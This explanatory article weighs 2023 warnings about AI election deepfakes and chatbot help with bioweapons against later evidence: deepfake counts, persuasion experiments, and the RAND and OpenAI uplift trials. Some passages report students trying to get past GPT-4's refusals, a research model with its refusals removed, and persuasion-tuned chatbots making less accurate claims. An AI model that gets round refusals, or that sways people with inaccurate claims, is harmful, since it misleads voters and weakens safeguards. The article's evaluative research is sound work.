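# Predictions of AI misuse and what happened: election deepfakes and help with bioweapons

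## What was predicted in 2023, by whom and for when

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It reached the general public at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to write and answer questions. Over the following year, politicians, executives and researchers warned that deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not) would disrupt the elections of 2024. They also warned that chatbots would soon help more people carry out biological attacks.

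Researchers have since checked both warnings by counting AI fakes in real elections and by running trials that compare people with and without AI help. Two camps cite the results in a wider dispute over how AI should be developed. The first, usually called "doomers", believes increasingly powerful AI could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, and generally wants governments to slow its development or regulate it strictly. The second, usually called "accelerationists", believes AI's benefits far outweigh its dangers and wants companies to build it faster. Both labels are informal and often derogatory, and several of the people who made the best-known predictions fit neither.

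### Four questions for a warning

Nobody can score a phrase like "a mess" or "a grave threat" as it stands. It helps to ask four things of each prediction:

1. What event did the person predict?
2. By what date?
3. On what condition?
4. Does the claim concern what AI can do, or harm that occurs?

Claims about what AI can do need to be judged separately from claims about the harm people will do with it. A chatbot could be able to guide someone through making a pathogen for years before anybody used it that way, so a lack of attacks doesn't refute a claim about ability. Nor does demonstrating the ability in a laboratory confirm that attacks will happen. The conditions attached to a prediction also matter. If an expert warns that something bad will happen unless companies act, and the warning leads them to act, the absence of harm fits the prediction.

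### The election warnings

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley brought up a paper on language models that predict how people will answer surveys, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use such predictions to steer voters. In the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman calls this "one of my areas of greatest concern". He was referring to models that persuade people in one-to-one conversation with what he called "interactive disinformation", and he noted that an election was due the next year. He also offered some reassurance, saying that people had learned quite quickly that a picture might be Photoshopped and that he thought AI would be "like that, but on steroids".

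Altman predicted very little about 2024 by the standard of the four questions. He named a worrying ability and an occasion when someone might use it, and he asked for company policies, regulation and public education in response. Evidence that conversations with chatbots fail to change people's minds would show that he was wrong, but an election without an AI scandal wouldn't.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, went further in June. "The 2024 elections are going to be a mess", he told CNBC, because social media companies had not solved the problem of false AI content and were shrinking the teams that police their platforms (Fox Business, *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*). At the Aspen Ideas Festival the same month, he predicted a campaign full of false information and said that "every side, every grassroots group and every politician will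 use generative AI" to hurt opponents (Axios, *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election*). Schmidt gave a date and said what people would do. His claim about "every politician" would be false if even one did not use generative AI this way, but he presumably did not mean it literally, and a looser reading needs a threshold for "mess" that he never gave.

Oren Etzioni, an AI expert and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, said in a December story carried by Fortune (2023), "I expect a tsunami of misinformation", but added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told VentureBeat that month to expect a "hot mess". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could shift voters' preferences, in a remark that Calvet-Bademunt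 quotes without a date. Schroeder and Winters (2023), writing for the privacy group EPIC, called the danger high but "not inevitable" in *Generative AI and Elections* and listed what voters, legislators and companies could do about it.

These warnings contain several claims that need different evidence. Etzioni's tsunami is a claim about the number of fakes, which can be tested by counting them. Jourová's bomb is a claim about votes, which a count can't test because a thousand fakes may persuade nobody and one may sway a close race. Schroeder and Winters described a subtler harm, in which a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake once everybody knows that AI can fake one. They cited a politician in India who had raised doubts about real audio clips in this way. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. A count of deepfakes wouldn't measure it, because it doesn't require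 a deepfake.

In an October 2023 poll of 1,017 American adults, 58% said that AI would increase the spread of false or misleading information in the 2024 presidential election. This included 31% who expected a large increase and 26% who expected a small one, with the missing point due to rounding (AP-NORC, 2023). Another 34% expected not much difference and 6% expected a decrease. The pollsters' summary, AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), describes the 58% as "concerned", but the question was about what people expected to happen. It also covered only the spread of falsehoods, not whether they would decide the result. Schroeder and Winters cite a different poll in which over half of Americans expected AI misinformation to affect who won.

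The AP-NORC poll's margin of error was 4.1 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so the confidence interval for its 58% result runs from 53.9% to 62.1%. If pollsters drew many samples in the same way and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the figure for the whole adult population. Since the poll's entire interval is above 50%, it's fair to say that a majority held this view. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for badly worded questions or differences between people who answer polls and people who don't.

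AI researchers were even more worried, though over a much longer period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,345 participants rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. "Substantial" or "extreme" concern was chosen by 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, by 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and by 73% for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The 86% figure is good evidence that experts took the subject seriously. But respondents could rate a scenario as very concerning either because it was likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't separate the two, so the figure is almost no evidence of what they expected in 2024.

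### The biology forecast

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 and gave two versions of his forecast that differ in an important way.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise that nobody can get from Google or textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply the rest, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He warned that the "range of actors" technically able to mount a large-scale attack could then grow considerably.

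He left out the condition when he spoke. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) has the same extrapolation and timeframe of two to three years, but the sentence ends with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Fox News and The Washington Times (2023) both reported the spoken version, without the condition. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, had already shortened it in his opening remarks to a forecast that some of the most severe biological dangers were two years away.

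In the spoken version, Amodei went on to describe the protections Anthropic had added to its own models, said that private action was not enough and asked Congress for mandatory testing. A listener could have worked out that he thought the risk avoidable, so it would be unfair to treat his remarks as a flat prediction of attacks. Anyone scoring the forecast should still use the written text, where he put the claim most carefully. He predicted that AI would become able to supply all the missing knowledge between July 2025 and July 2026 if there were no adequate safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and platform rules by which companies try to stop misuse. The whole claim is about ability, and even the "range of actors" sentence covers who could mount an attack, not whether anyone will.

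The condition makes the forecast more sensible but also harder to disprove, because its defenders can credit the safeguards if no attack comes. To address this, researchers can measure what models can do with their safeguards off, or at least record which version they tested. Amodei's condition was also hard to meet. He told the senators that the danger might remain even if careful companies succeeded, because somebody could steal a model, build one from scratch or adapt one released for anyone to download.

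Because plenty of dangerous information is already public, his comparison with Google and textbooks also suggests measuring how much AI adds to it. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they already had. In a typical uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use an LLM or an internet-only group that may search the web but not use an LLM, then compare how well the groups do. In some trials, volunteers write plans or answer questions. In others, they handle real biological material in a wet lab, which is slower and more expensive but closer to what people fear.

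Two groups will differ a little by luck even if the LLM is useless. Suppose the LLM group averages 6 points out of 10 and the internet-only group 5. By convention, statisticians call this gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. If the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from minus 1 to plus 3, it includes zero, so this is a null result, a study that finds no statistically significant difference. But the interval also includes plus 3, so the result is compatible both with an LLM that does nothing and with one that helps a great deal. It does not prove that there is no uplift. Small trials are especially likely to be inconclusive in this way because they produce wide intervals.

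### Forecasts from the other side

In October 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered claims that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalised. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they predicted "at best modest effects" from each change.

On quantity, they argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehoods were already free and abundant online, yet the average user saw few of them, while a small group of very active partisans sought them out, so producing more of them cheaply would change little. On quality, they noted that Photoshop had offered convincing fakes for decades, a precedent Altman had used for the opposite purpose. They added that AI could help reliable news outlets too. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to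 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. On personal targeting, they argued that reaching people is expensive, that AI doesn't make it cheaper, and that targeted political messages have small effects anyway.

They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with healthy news media, and that they could not rule out larger harm elsewhere. They wrote that "time will tell" and set no date. They also put aside as entirely speculative the idea that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then feed them falsehoods. That is close to the one-on-one persuasion that Altman had described to the Senate. The best-argued reply therefore only partly addressed the best-known worry, and an uneventful 2024 would support the sceptics on deepfakes without settling much about persuasive chatbots. Two of the three, Simon and Altay (2025), later judged that the year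 had borne them out, writing in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the outsized effects people predicted for 2024 did not happen.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote the accelerationists' best-known statement of the year, an essay that Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, dates to 6 June. In the essay, published on his firm's site, a16z, he dismissed the fear that AI would ruin society through misinformation and hate speech, and urged the West to push AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can". He had money at stake, since his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME.

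Andreessen asked people who fear that AI will cause extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis?", but his own essay made hardly any claim with a date or a number that could turn out false. He conceded that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He proposed enforcing existing laws, which already make it a crime to build a bioweapon, and using AI for defence, including biological defence. A trial could therefore find that AI helps people make bioweapons a great deal, or not at all, without contradicting him. He disagreed with Amodei about what to do, since Amodei wanted compulsory testing before companies could release new models.

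### Whose predictions these were

A failed election warning counts against the people who gave it, and most of them did not speak for the "doomers", who believe AI may end in catastrophe. Schmidt was a former technology executive, Jourová was a public official, and Schroeder and Winters worked on privacy. A person could accept their warnings without sharing the doomers' belief, or share that belief without accepting the warnings. Altman is harder to classify, because he asked the Senate for a licensing system for the most powerful models while running the company that led the race to build them. Elon Musk and others signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training such models. CNN reported that Altman agreed with parts of the letter but thought it was the wrong approach.

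Some of the election warnings did come from the worried camp, however. Amodei and his two fellow witnesses in July, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When Blumenthal asked them about immediate threats to the 2024 election, Amodei named deepfakes and propaganda. Bengio feared that people would cheaply retrain freely available models to act as internet trolls. Russell described disinformation tailored to one person using everything that person had ever posted, and said that "we can do that for a million people before lunch". They were describing what AI made possible, and none of them forecast that it would change the result. The election was not their main subject either. Amodei had listed misinformation among the short-term risks and asked the senators to focus most on biology, while Russell said that most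 of his work concerned how to keep control of machines more capable than people.

The verdict on doomers' forecasts also depends on how broadly one defines "doomer". Andreessen called the misinformation worry a "relatively recent doomer concern" that had branched off from the older fear of extinction. By his definition, Schmidt's bad forecast counts as a doomer's. If the term covers only people who expect catastrophe from AI, Schmidt's forecast is little evidence about doomers, and Amodei's biology forecast is the better test of their judgment. Even Amodei is an imperfect example, because he told the senators that abandoning the technology would hand it to America's adversaries, and his company had released a new model that same month.

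## Elections: counts of AI fakes and experiments on persuasion

The best-known counts of AI fakes in the 2024 elections come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Researchers led by Sam Stockwell published reports in May, September and November that year. Each time, they found no good evidence that AI had changed the result of an election, though the strength of that finding depends on their methods.

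### The CETaS counts

In May the researchers reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%. The 112 included elections still to come in 2024 as well as those held since January 2023, according to *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024). There had been little chance yet to disrupt some of the upcoming elections, so the rate among completed elections was probably higher. An election counted as one of the 19 whether it had one fake or a hundred.

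CETaS compared election results with polls to look for effects of AI fakes, and found no clear gap, according to TechInformed. This comparison would reveal a fake that turned a comfortable poll lead into a defeat, but not one that shifted the vote by a point or two, because polls are often wrong by more than that. It would also miss a fake that had already moved the polls.

According to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, the September report listed 16 confirmed viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that his team had monitored "open-source literature" on AI in the UK campaign, which in practice meant largely news reports. The count therefore covers fakes that spread widely and that somebody identified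 as AI and wrote about. It leaves out clips shared only in private WhatsApp groups and fakes so convincing that nobody questioned them. A small number of fakes can also reach a large audience. Some fake audio clips of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had reached 1.5 million views by May 2024.

CETaS's November report found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the American campaign than in that year's earlier elections, according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three prominent deepfakes spread. One was a parody of Kamala Harris, and its spread peaked after Elon Musk reshared it. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during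 the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Three news providers and a fact-checking organisation were among its ten biggest amplifiers, because their reports that it was fake also showed it to more people.

Stockwell gives two main reasons for the small effect. First, AI accounted for little of the misleading content in circulation, compared with false statements by politicians and influencers. Second, people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions rather than winning over undecided voters. The evidence for the second reason is weaker, because CETaS could see who shared the clips but not how viewers voted. A fake could also affect an election by making some partisans angry enough to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

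### Meta's figures

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it can see far more than outside researchers. In December 2024, its president of global affairs wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way". He reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections.

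The numerator of that fraction covers only political and social content, while the denominator covers misinformation on every subject. If political and social topics made up a fifth of what fact-checkers rated, for example, an overall share of 1% would mean that AI accounted for 5% of political and social misinformation. According to VICE, the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found a similar share when it examined about 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the US election, 6% of which involved generative AI. That is still low, but it is several times Meta's number.

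Meta's fraction does not measure effects on votes. It also leaves out posts that no fact-checker rated, most private messages and everything on other platforms. Clegg noted that fake videos linked to Russia had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

He added that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Joe Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US election. The refusals show that people wanted such pictures, but many may have wanted them as a joke, and one person could have made dozens of requests. The figure also excludes requests that succeeded, and it doesn't measure how many refused users went to another company's generator.

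Meta had an interest in both numbers because it builds AI models, sells political advertising, would have to obey any new rules and was assessing its own policies. Outsiders can't easily check its assessment, which is why Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, asked for better access to platform data. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, so there is no comparable American figure for later elections.

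### Checking every image

A better method is to collect a large set of posts and check every image in it. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) did this for the federal election of April 2025. The researchers took 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and ran a program trained to tell AI-generated images from real ones. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. In a test on hand-checked images, it had correctly identified 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the AI-generated ones. If it was equally accurate on the full set, the true share was about 6.6%. The researchers call all of these images deepfakes, although many were jokes, art or symbolic pictures rather than false depictions of real people.

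In one study of images on X, AI images made up 7.9% of the total but drew only 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. Simon, Altay and Mercier had predicted this in 2023, arguing that a bigger supply of fakes would not bring a bigger audience. However, realistic fabricated scenes, though rare, attracted more views than most other kinds of political AI image. The study covered less than a week and did not include video.

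X carried even more AI content during the 2024 US campaign. Chen and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), estimated that roughly 12% of images in ordinary users' posts about the presidential election were AI-generated. Etzioni was right to expect a great deal of AI material, but he had predicted a tsunami of misinformation, and most of what these detectors find isn't misinformation.

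### The cases people cite as exceptions

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. The timing was damaging because Slovak law restricts campaigning and coverage just before a vote. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five points. But Fico's party had led most polls that year, and nobody has measured how many voters heard the clip and changed their minds. The case shows that someone could release a plausible fake at a damaging time, but not that the fake decided the election.

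In January 2024, a robocall used an AI-cloned voice of Biden to urge Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning it and said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. Biden won the primary easily even though supporters had to write in his name. The call may have kept some people at home, but it clearly didn't change the winner. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) groups the call with the fake videos that a China-based operation spread before Taiwan's election that month, and notes that people quickly exposed both.

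Romania is the only one of these cases in which a court threw out a result. In December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won. The court mentioned the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in its ruling. However, the intelligence documents that the government had declassified two days earlier mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and undisclosed payments to influencers, neither of which requires generative AI. No particular deepfake was central to the case. Romania is therefore strong evidence that online manipulation can disrupt an election, but weak evidence about AI fakes.

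### Chatbots that change people's minds

Two large experiments published in December 2025 tested what Altman had worried about, chatbots that persuade people in conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told the LLM which position to argue for, then compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across the versions tested was 9.4 points. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

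They also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which Russell had described to the Senate, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence worked much better, but made its claims less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting tuned for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Extra training also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so safeguards on the leading companies' chatbots wouldn't stop a determined campaign.

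Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot arguing for either Harris or Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). The larger effect was about four times that of conventional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

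These points measure how warmly people feel about a candidate, so a shift of 3.9 doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AFP that about one in 25 respondents in the US, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, switched their voting intention. He added that intentions "aren't the same as actual votes" (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

The effect on an election depends on how many people would talk to such a chatbot. If a campaign drew 5% of voters into a conversation and one in 25 of them switched to its candidate, 0.2% of the electorate would change sides. That would move the gap between two candidates by 0.4 points, enough to decide only a very close race. The 5% may be too high. Participants in the experiments were paid and knew they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have long, fact-heavy political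 conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life, although their own participants averaged seven turns when only two were required for payment. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that real voters also hear the other side and can ignore the chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment with 3,600 people in the US and UK, suggests that dislike of being canvassed by AI may limit how many people it reaches.

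There is now little doubt that AI has this ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive. The paper also cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now hold two-way text conversations with voters. Altman was right about what the technology could do. Neither experiment shows that anyone used it to sway the 2024 election, and he hadn't predicted that anyone would.

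### The elections of 2025 and 2026

*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, November 2025) describes newer forms of misuse: financial scams, attempts to keep people from voting, fakes that are harder to debunk, and false material planted online for chatbots to repeat. Stockwell also blamed some political parties for making matters worse.

Two votes in October 2025 illustrate the change. Days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. In May 2024, CETaS had listed false withdrawals among the likely tactics. Connolly still won, with about 63% of the vote. In the Netherlands, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party ran a Facebook page that posted AI images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, including one of him being arrested. Wilders apologised. Timmermans's party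 did badly, but many other things affected its vote, and nobody has isolated the effect of the images.

American campaigns have also been using more AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found that detectable AI content had risen significantly and that campaigns often failed to disclose it. They also cite a Wesleyan Media Project figure of nearly $80 million spent on airing AI ads on television in the 2026 election cycle.

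We can infer from spending what advertisers thought worth buying, but not what voters believed or whether any seat changed hands. The growth in spending makes Schmidt's forecast look early as well as exaggerated. He described politicians routinely using generative AI, which probably fits 2026 better than the year he named.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People have drawn different lessons from how little deepfakes appeared to disrupt the 2024 elections. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies elections at Syracuse University, told Tech Brew (2024) that the worries about deepfakes "didn't really come to pass" and called AI "a red herring" compared with larger electoral problems. Clegg, whose company stood to gain from a relaxed view of AI, reached a similar conclusion. Stockwell found the lack of evidence of disruption reassuring but said "there can be no complacency". None of the three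 is strictly a doomer or an accelerationist, but both camps can cite their findings.

People who gave or agreed with the warnings can reply that the harm stayed small because companies and governments acted on them. Some evidence supports this. Meta and dozens of other companies signed an accord on deceptive election content in February 2024, and Meta's image generator rejected those 590,000 requests. After the New Hampshire call, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-cloned voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. Yet Clegg credited Meta's "existing policies and processes", which weakens the claim that the warnings of 2023 produced the defences.

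If defences were the main reason for the small effect, harmful fakes should have done better where defences were weak. X is a useful test because there is little sign that its moderators were singling out AI images. In the Canadian study, 13.8% of AI images had disappeared from X six months later, against 13.0% of other images. Harmful AI images still drew only 0.1% of views. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates in states that restrict deceptive AI content with candidates elsewhere, and found no measurable overall difference in AI use, apart from modestly lower use in federal races. That is weaker evidence, because most of the laws cover only deceptive material and the researchers counted all AI content.

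Refusals and takedowns could help explain why there were few fakes, but they can't explain why, in CETaS's account, the people who saw the fakes mostly agreed with them already. Safeguards probably account for some of the gap between the warnings and the outcome, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for most of it.

Warnings can also do damage. Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, said that fear of interference can harm democracy as much as the malicious content does. During the British campaign, people wrongly claimed that a Reform UK candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell said that exaggerated talk about AI had created the conditions in which such rumours thrive.

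## Bioweapons: the RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024

Amodei's forecast was about what AI would make people able to do, which could not be settled by counting attacks. Researchers instead ran uplift trials, which compare people who have an LLM with people who don't. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published the first on 25 January 2024, and OpenAI published a larger one six days later. Both used models from 2023, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the two groups. Some commentators soon cited the trials as proof that the fear was baseless, but the results were too weak to prove that.

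### RAND's twelve teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. They wrote four fictional scenarios and assigned three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The paper does not identify the two models, which dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work.

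Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, then scored again. Each plan received one score for its biology and one for its operations, and the researchers combined the two by multiplying them and taking the square root. This is sensible because a plan with useless biology will fail even if its logistics are good. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, though both have an ordinary average of 3.

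The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the LLM teams 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither gap was statistically significant. No plan came close to 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" range begins.

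RAND did not publish a confidence interval for this null result, so we calculated one. The researchers report a t-value of -0.49, which is the gap divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if they repeated the trial. Dividing the gap of -0.22 by -0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. With only 12 teams, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors to either side, from roughly -1.2 to +0.8. The LLMs may therefore have made the plans a good deal worse or moderately better. An uplift of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, from the "untenable" part of the scale into the "problematic" part, but still far from a plan that would work.

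Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem, writing that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 and that they would need one ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22. But by our calculation, a gap had to reach about 1.0 to count as significant, so the trial would have missed a true uplift of exactly 1.0 about half the time.

One unusual team can also distort the results of a trial this small. An internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored 2.99, the lowest of the four. That scenario was the only one in which the LLM teams did better on average.

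### The three extra teams

RAND added three more teams, all with an LLM, to one of the scenarios but left them out of the main comparison. Two of these teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. Amodei had worried about people like these, and the LLMs didn't make them experts. But no similar team worked with the internet alone, so the LLMs could have helped them a little.

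The third team knew LLMs very well but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added it after noticing that the other teams were struggling to get useful answers. The third team scored 5.24, the highest of all. Taken alone, that score would be some evidence that LLMs help people who know how to use them.

After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, the researchers concluded that its members had done well on the biology by reading published academic papers carefully, not by using the LLM, and that they hadn't relied on it for the main tactics either. The score is also doubtful. The team finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would leave this plan at about 4.7, below the 5.11 of the best regular team. RAND concluded that who was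 on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM. The result is still somewhat worrying, because people with no training in biology wrote one of the best plans using the open literature.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which people worked alone instead of in teams, on five research tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes each instead of one long plan. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Outside experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had used GPT-4.

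Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though OpenAI noted that LLMs write at length, so part of this could come from participants pasting in more text. Participants with GPT-4 weren't measurably faster or more inventive, and they didn't find the tasks easier.

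Either their expertise or the version of GPT-4 they used could explain why the experts appeared to benefit more from AI than the students did. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. Refusals occurred in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and the company warned against comparing the two groups.

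### Why 0.88 points did not count as significant

OpenAI reported no significant differences because it had corrected for multiple comparisons. If researchers test a useless LLM once, at the usual threshold of 0.05, they have a 5% chance of a false positive, a result that looks like uplift but is luck. Testing five measures on five tasks for two groups of people takes 50 such tests. Researchers should then expect two or three false positives, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%.

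OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With fifty tests, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.001. This makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a gap would have to be almost twice as large to count as statistically significant.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not made the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It didn't specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both, though the experts' gain was much larger. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests.

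Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake and hid a worrying result. He wrote that it is meant to stop researchers from making many comparisons without a hypothesis and reporting whichever results look significant by chance. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that an LLM makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once.

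I think Marcus is mostly right, since a correction for dozens of separate tests is far too strict for one average. But accuracy was only one of five measures in the paper, and the correction is meant to guard against picking the measure with the largest gain after seeing the results. Repeating the trial with more experts and a single test that the researchers commit to in advance, as Marcus proposed, would settle the question.

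Two of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent like coin tosses, because the same people did every task. If luck had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on all five. He also noted that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, against one of the 25 without it. If five of the 50 would have reached it with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put four or more of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

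OpenAI's trial is best read as weak evidence that access to a model that doesn't refuse gives experts a modest uplift. The company similarly wrote that such access "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", but that it didn't know whether an increase of this size mattered.

### What the trials could not test

Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants. OpenAI's trial would then have shown uplift, while RAND's would have shown that LLMs hindered the teams using them, because those teams scored lower.

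OpenAI questioned whether statistical significance is the right standard. Statisticians designed the usual tests mainly to avoid false positives, but OpenAI argued that in a safety test a false negative could be much worse. A company that misses a real danger could help somebody kill a great many people, whereas a false alarm wastes money on safeguards. This is a good reason to look at the top of the confidence interval and not just at whether the interval includes zero. However, OpenAI admitted that nobody had worked out how much uplift is too much. Marcus thought that even a tiny effect could be disastrous, because one successful attacker is enough. If so, the average score is the wrong thing to measure, and a trial with 25 people in each group is too small to reveal much about rare successes.

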